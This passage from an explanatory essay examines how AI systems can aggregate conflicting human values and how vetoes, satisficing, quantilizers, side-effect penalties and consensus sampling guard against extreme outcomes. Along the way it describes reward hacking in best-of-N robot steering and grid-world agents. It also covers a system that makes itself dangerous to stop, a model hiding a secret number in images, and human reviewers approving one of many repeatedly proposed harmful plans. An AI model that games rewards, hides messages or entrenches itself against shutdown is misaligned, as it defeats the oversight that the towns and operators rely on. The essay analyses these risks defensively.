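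The rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. A group with 10% of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above 55%, however it answers. That is far more than its share, but ordinary training has no comparable limit.

### Who gains and who loses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* compares several social objectives using people's choices in four domains: who should get a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom to save in a trolley problem, and which chatbot answer is better. It describes the options by 5 to 20 features, such as a kidney patient's time on the waiting list. It then estimates how much weight each participant gives each feature and scores how well a system would serve that person. A score of zero means the system serves them no better than choosing at random between the two options, and a negative score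 means it harms them.

The study examines the utilitarian sum, the same sum with a guaranteed minimum for each person, ordinary training from human feedback, and a random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. Ordinary training resembles a random dictatorship if the system gives answers in the proportions its reward model predicts. In the example with a 51.2% split, such a system would give X about half the time. If developers instead push the system hard towards high scores, the outcome follows the Borda ranking and the system gives X almost always.

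The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Under each of the three rules without a minimum, some of them did worse than they would have with random choices. Their preferences ran against the direction in which the system moved. A minimum removed the losses below the chosen level but reduced average welfare, and higher minimums reduced it more.

That loss was due to a few people. When the researchers removed one of them from the data, the system could move back closer to the utilitarian choice, and everyone else gained. C's veto over P similarly leaves A and B worse off. The system can always guarantee everyone a minimum of zero, because choosing at random gives everyone exactly zero. This minimum works like the unanimity rule with random choice as the status quo, and raising it as far as possible leads to maximin.

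Participants often wanted opposite things in the trolley problems and the chatbot comparisons, but in the kidney and food cases they disagreed mainly about how much each factor mattered. The random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible total in all four domains. It also gives people no reason to exaggerate how strong their preferences are, whereas they can gain by doing so under ordinary training.

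Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The fitted preferences predicted about 88% of new choices about kidneys, 80% about food and 75% about chatbot answers, but only 60% of those in trolley problems, where guessing would get half right. The food study had only 19 participants. The results describe individuals, and the study leaves effects between demographic groups for later research. But they show that ordinary disagreement among chatbot users is enough for a utilitarian system to leave some people worse off than random answers would.

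### Whether universal alignment is impossible

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that no single system can satisfy the moral standards of every group. In their model, each group judges every action in a given situation acceptable or unacceptable. A system is universally aligned if it takes only actions that all groups accept, which is a satisficing rule applied to groups.

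One argument that a single AI system can't align with everyone depends on three assumptions. Each group has a consistent moral framework, at least two groups disagree about some action in some situation, and the system can't avoid the conflict by doing something that no group accepts, such as giving an empty reply.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because groups that disagree about one action can still agree on another. If each river town accepts anything worth at least 45 to it, A accepts P and C rejects it, but all three accept Q. Universal alignment is impossible only when no action is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues call the groups' standards "irreconcilably disjoint" when they state the result, but their formal assumption requires only a single disputed action. The abstract of the version listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, still presents *Mission Impossible*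 as showing that conflicting judgments about the same actions are enough to rule out universal alignment.

Habib and colleagues also argue that combining views can produce a system that fails every group. If each group accepts only its own favourite action, a system that chooses all of these actions equally often will sometimes do something unacceptable to each group. But maximizing total welfare doesn't require an equal mixture. If an acceptable action is worth 1 to a group and any other action is worth 0, always choosing one group's favourite produces the same expected total and satisfies that group. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for the equal mixture, but that theorem is about voters who gain by misreporting their preferences.

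A third result allows degrees of acceptance. Suppose three groups each rate their own favourite action 1 and the others' favourites 0.1, and each needs an average of at least 0.5. An equal mixture of the three favourites gives each group only 0.4, and adding more such groups lowers the average further. An action that every group rated 0.8 would satisfy them all, but the result rules this out by assuming that each group gives a low rating to everything except its favourite.

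How often acceptable sets overlap therefore depends on the people involved, not on logic alone. In the ethical questions that Dong and colleagues studied, at least one AI answer was acceptable to everyone in just over half the cases. Longer lists of answers might have raised that share. In the remaining cases, the groups would still need a vote, a maximin rule or some other way to proceed, so the practical problem is real even though the general impossibility claim is too strong.

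Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they would accept or veto, as well as which they prefer. Ordinary reward models lack this information, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the person found both fine or both intolerable.

### What developers say about acceptable behaviour

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide variety of people could reasonably accept. Anthropic adds that this doesn't mean being bland or trying to please everyone. The standard resembles a satisficing rule because it depends on what people could accept rather than what they would most like. But the qualifiers "where feasible" and "reasonably" mean that Claude has to judge which objections count, so no group gets a veto. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing such a document also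 involves combining conflicting principles, and a system trained on it has to use discretion when they clash.

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour. OpenAI found broad agreement and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. Agreement on average doesn't show that every group finds the rules acceptable, and OpenAI decided which objections would lead to changes.

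## Do vetoes and thresholds protect against extreme AI outcomes?

So far we have assumed that the utilities in the river example are right and that the towns have only five options. An AI system that plans for many people must estimate what they value, and it may search through far more plans than they could list. A small error in the estimates can then determine which plan it picks.

### Edge instantiation

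In *Edge instantiation* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the plan that scores highest on a stated objective will usually be an extreme one that people wouldn't recognise as what they asked for. Bill Hibbard had once suggested using pictures of smiling people to train an AI to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with microscopic smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains more generally that if an objective depends on only some features of a plan, maximizing it tends to push the other features to extremes, as with the size of the faces in this example.

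Forbidding one extreme plan often leads to another. In a second thought experiment, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its owners forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other machines that carry the water.

A simulated robot arm has already shown a mild version of the problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the arm generate several possible movements, predict the result of each and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. They deliberately added errors to the predictions. When the arm had to place a frying pan, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the true score of the chosen movements fell from just above zero to just below it.

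### Whether many values are safer than one

One might expect a system that serves many parties to avoid such outcomes. The argument has four steps.

1. An extreme outcome of this kind destroys something important.
2. Anything important matters to at least one party.
3. The joint objective includes every party's values.
4. The extreme outcome therefore gets a low joint score, and a system that maximizes the score will choose something else.

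The last step doesn't follow from the others, because a joint score can be high even when one party loses badly. In the river example, P has the largest total, although C loses 30 points under it.

The third step is also doubtful. The objective includes only what the system's models of the parties contain, and all the models can lack the same value. This is most likely for things that everyone takes for granted. If people compare thousands of plans that all leave the air breathable, the system can't infer from their choices how much they value air. A joint compromise is still one objective, and a system that maximizes it will search for extreme plans just as hard as if it served one person. Critch's shifting weights don't solve this, since they change how much each party's values count without adding a value that every model lacks.

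Suppose an AI system sets the level of groundwater pumping for the three towns, x, between 0 and 10. Each town starts with a utility of 40, and the system estimates that pumping will raise it to 40 + 8x. Pumping also makes the ground sink, which lowers each town's utility by 2x² points, but none of the models includes this effect.

| Pumping level | Estimated utility of each town | True utility of each town |
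|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 56 | 48 |
| 4 | 72 | 40 |
| 10 | 120 | −80 |

Level 10 has the highest estimated total, the highest product of estimated gains and the highest minimum estimated utility. The utilitarian sum, the Nash solution and maximin therefore all choose it, and every town ends up 120 points worse off than before.

The rules select different levels if one model is right. Suppose C's model includes the cost of sinking ground and the other two still omit it. Maximizing the sum then selects level 6, which gives each town a true utility of 16. The Nash solution selects level 3, which gives each town 46, and maximin selects level 2, which gives each the best possible utility, 48. A veto for C rules out everything above level 4, so a system that maximizes the sum within that limit leaves the towns at 40, no worse off than when they started.

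Rules that protect each party therefore make better use of a warning that appears in only one model, but they are also more vulnerable to a false alarm. If C's model is wrong and the ground doesn't sink, maximin still stops at level 2 and gives each town 56 points when it could have had 120.

### Checking the real plan

When every model omits the harm, a veto that the system calculates from those models is useless, because level 10 appears to give each town 80 extra points. A veto held by the towns themselves could work. If C's engineers study the plan and realise that the ground will sink, C can block it even if A and B noticed nothing.

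Khattar and colleagues tested a veto based on a robot simulator's predictions. Their filter discarded every movement predicted to break a safety rule, then chose the remaining one with the highest score for the task. The simulator typically misplaced objects by about ten centimetres in each direction. With five candidate movements, the filter let through an unsafe one in 95 decisions. With 75 candidates, it did so in 161, because a larger set includes more movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. They conclude that no rule based on the simulator's predictions can remove these mistakes.

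When the arm chose by a weighted score for safety and progress, more search made it slightly safer overall. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 reduced the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 9.1%, averaged over all tasks and three kinds of simulator error. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors prevented most of the possible improvement.

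Human reviewers can fail in a similar way if a system keeps proposing plans until they approve one. Suppose a reviewer misses the flaw in 1% of harmful plans. If the system submits 100 such plans, the chance that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If three towns review each plan and miss flaws independently, the chance that all three approve at least one of the 100 plans falls to about 0.01%. But if they all rely on the system's own summary, they will probably miss the same flaws, and the two extra vetoes will add little protection.

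Agreement between AI reviewers can be equally uninformative. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines groups of language models that discuss medical questions until they agree. On one set of exam questions, the strength of their final agreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.512 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure of how the agreement had formed scored 0.696. When the models saw evidence against their answer, they abandoned a wrong consensus 14% to 26.5% of the time, but a correct one only 3.3% to 5.5%. Presenting opposing evidence could therefore help a group that relies on unanimous approval judge whether that approval is sound.

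### Which acceptable plan the system takes

A satisficing system doesn't have to look for the highest score, but whether it avoids extreme plans depends on how it searches among those that meet its threshold. If each town must have an estimated utility of at least 50, every pumping level from 1.25 to 10 qualifies. A system that tries small changes first will stop at 1.25, where each town's true utility is about 47. A system that picks a qualifying level at random has a 69% chance of going above 4 and leaving the towns worse off than before.

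*Edge instantiation* considers two ways to make the cauldron-filling AI a satisficer. In one, the AI scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, and it maximizes its expected score. It can still build more machines and keep refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. In the other, the AI accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Adding four buckets and shutting down meets this threshold, but so does flooding the workshop. If part of the search is biased toward flooding for an unrelated reason, such as saving disk space, the threshold won't rule that plan out. The AI could also meet the threshold by building another AI that maximizes.

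Limiting the reward during training doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned a limited reward for relieving artificial "needs", and some had an action that reset those needs directly. No agent could earn more than 0.75 in total from its needs, and in every layout Metoyer checked, reaching the goal earned more reward than any way of failing to reach it. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored learning in every run. The experiment shows a separate weakness of limited rewards, because the agents failed to find the best policy rather than finding an extreme one.

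A more careful design sets upper limits as well as lower ones. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an agent a target region within which the expected totals of several measures must fall. For example, it might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total, for at most €1 each. At each step the agent chooses an action that keeps the target region within reach, and when several actions do, designers can make it favour the cautious ones.

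The target could be an estimated gain of 10 to 16 points for each town. This limits pumping to between 1.25 and 2, and every level in that range is good for the towns. The upper limit works because the unmeasured damage grows with the measured benefit. If the system could obtain the same water by poisoning a lake, the limit wouldn't exclude that plan. The guarantee from Dima and colleagues also covers only expected totals, and it holds only if the agent's model of the world is correct. If no plan meets the target, the towns again have no acceptable plan.

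### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which does specify how to choose among good plans. It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might carry out, ranks them by estimated utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work, which she presented in 2016.

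Let p(a) be the probability of plan a in the ordinary distribution. The quantilizer picks each plan in the best fraction with probability p(a)/q and never picks the others. (A plan on the borderline gets part of this probability.) If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that plan a would cause, then

expected harm ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of an ordinary plan. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought to measure.

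Suppose the five original river options are equally likely and q = 0.4. The quantilizer keeps the two with the largest totals, P and R, and picks one of them with equal probability. C loses 30 points under P and nothing under R, so its expected loss is 15. If the choice were made at random from all five options, C would face a 20% chance of P and an expected loss of 6. The quantilizer's expected loss for C is 2.5 times as large, which is exactly the limit of 1/0.4. If the quantilizer ranks options by their lowest utility instead, it chooses between Q and R, and C loses nothing. The group still has to decide how to combine the parties' utilities.

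With q = 0.001, the harm can be up to 1,000 times the ordinary level. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 1,000. If one in 1,000 is catastrophic, the guarantee gives no protection, because the best-ranked thousandth could consist entirely of such plans. With q = 0.4, the chance of catastrophe for the same plans would be at most 0.25%.

Taylor proved that no method with the same guarantee achieves a higher estimated utility. The guarantee has to hold even if all the harm comes from a single plan, so no plan a can have a probability above p(a)/q. Within that limit, a method does best by giving the highest-ranked plans as much probability as possible.

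*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If the towns have always pumped too much, imitating their ordinary plans won't stop the ground from sinking. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a harm arises only from a particular combination of ten choices. If the system makes each choice separately with q = 0.4, that combination can become 2.5¹⁰ (about 9,500) times as likely.

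In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey argues that the method gives the best guarantee if plans can be much worse than their estimated utility but not much better. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximizing may do better. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the ordinary distribution, with q = 1, gives any guarantee. With q below 1, a quantilizer might keep the ordinary risks while discarding the plans whose hidden benefits made those risks worthwhile.

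A system that avoids the plans it rates highest also does less well when its estimates are right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this loss will be too large for limited optimization to be a worthwhile safety measure. That objection is strong for a company selling a general assistant, but it matters less for a few irreversible decisions, where the towns might gladly give up some benefit to avoid ruin.

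Developers of language models use a similar but milder method. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a method that generates several answers and usually picks one with a high score. Beyond a certain point, favouring high scores more strongly lowers the true quality of the answers. Khattar and colleagues tried the method with 75 candidates on their robot arm. When the simulator exaggerated the arm's response to commands, the best setting reduced safety violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. With errors in the objects' positions, a different setting reduced them from 9.8% to 8.2%. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers, for which the reward model is least reliable.

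### What counts as doing nothing

A veto protects people only if the outcome that follows it is tolerable. The status quo bias of the unanimity rule is harder to assess when an AI system is already acting, because the status quo could mean the situation before the system acted, what would have happened without it, or what will happen if it stops now. Suppose three towns each had a utility of 40 when they all agreed to let an AI system manage their dam. A coming storm would have reduced each town to 20 if the system had never touched the dam. The system has opened the dam to strengthen it, and if it stops now, each town will fall to 0. Finishing the work properly would leave each town at 35, while a hasty repair would leave each at 5.

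| Default | Each town's utility | Proper repair (35) | Hasty repair (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last agreed state | 40 | vetoed | vetoed |
| The world without the AI | 20 | permitted | vetoed |
| Stopping now | 0 | permitted | permitted |

If each town vetoes anything worse than the last agreed state, the system has to stop, and the towns get the worst result. If they instead veto only plans worse than stopping now, they have to accept even the hasty repair. A system could exploit this second rule by first making itself dangerous to stop. The best default is the world without the AI, but someone has to estimate what that world would have been like, which gets harder the longer the system has been running.

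Research on side effects, the unintended changes an AI makes while pursuing its goal, uses much the same three defaults. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Victoria Krakovna and others penalized an agent for moving the world away from a baseline. The baseline could be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state that would follow if it did nothing at the current step.

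Alamdari and colleagues' own method gives the agent extra reward according to how well others will be able to pursue their goals afterwards. The designer chooses how to combine the effects on others:

- the average, which resembles the utilitarian sum;
- the worst case among the goals others might have;
- the result for whoever does worst, as under maximin;
- the average, but with no credit for making anyone better off than in the starting state.

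In one example, an agent plays with a doll and leaves it for the next agent, who may enter from any of several places. If the first agent optimizes the average outcome for the next agent, it leaves the doll close to most of the entrances. If it optimizes the worst case, it makes the longest possible walk to the doll as short as it can. If it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of the possible next agents.

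Giving even a little weight to others can prevent a large harm. In another test, two agents needed the same key to finish their work. When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key, scoring −24 while the second scored −123. When it gave the second agent's score slightly more than 1% of the weight it gave its own, it returned the key, and the scores became −25 and −33.

This is still a sum rather than a veto, so a large enough gain for the agent can outweigh harm to others. The method also needs estimates of what others value. A worst case covers only the goals the designer listed, so it would miss the sinking ground if nobody had listed it. Alamdari and colleagues add that people's rewards may be on different scales, and that an agent might leave its task unfinished to escape the penalty for its effects on others.

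One could try to protect unlisted values by preserving people's ability to pursue many different goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that measures this ability, gives extra weight to people who have little of it and favours high scores without always choosing the highest. They suggest that this might be safer than maximizing utility directly, but that depends on the measure of power, which could also omit something important.

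### Making it easier to block than to act

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act only where these improved wishes agree. He wanted objections to count for more than support, so preventing a narrow range of futures would take much less agreement than steering humanity into one. A strong, clear objection from 10% of people might defeat a weak, confused preference of 60%. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

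This asymmetry makes sense if a mistaken action can do lasting damage and a mistaken refusal only causes delay. It makes less sense when delay can also do lasting damage, as when the storm is approaching the dam. The objections are also only the AI's predictions of what improved versions of people would say. If its model of those people lacks the value at stake, it will predict no objection. Real people who can still refuse provide a separate check. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and human values may not converge in the way it requires.

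Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a precise rule for when to refuse. They are concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. Their method combines k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, a randomly chosen model produces an output. The method accepts it with a probability equal to

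(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The method always accepts an output that all three models give the same probability. If the third model produces an output half the time and the two safe models each produce it once in 10,000 times, the method accepts it about 0.06% of the time. The safe models can in effect veto the third model's output without having to detect what is wrong with it.

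With R rounds, the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If that average is one in a million, the probability of harm with ten rounds is at most ten in a million. More rounds make abstention less likely. Suppose the two safe models overlap by 0.2, meaning that the lower of their probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs, is 0.2. The method then abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and 4% with thirty. The limit on harm has the same form as a quantilizer's, with R in place of 1/q, but the trusted distribution comes from the safe models instead of ordinary human plans.

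Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would produce an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one in this test. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, and the source that hid the number used a simple scheme that made its images easy to reject.

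The guarantee is of little use if all the models share a fault. An attack that works on every model will also work on the combination, and models trained on similar data may all omit the same value. The method can also abstain too often to be useful, because even safe language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains and tries to identify and exclude unsafe models. This version helps when an answer is essential, but it cannot refuse when no answer has enough support.

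The harm caused by an abstention depends on the task. If an AI system abstains from generating an image, the user can try again or draw one. If a system managing a dam abstains halfway through a repair, the nearby towns need an engineer who can finish the job.
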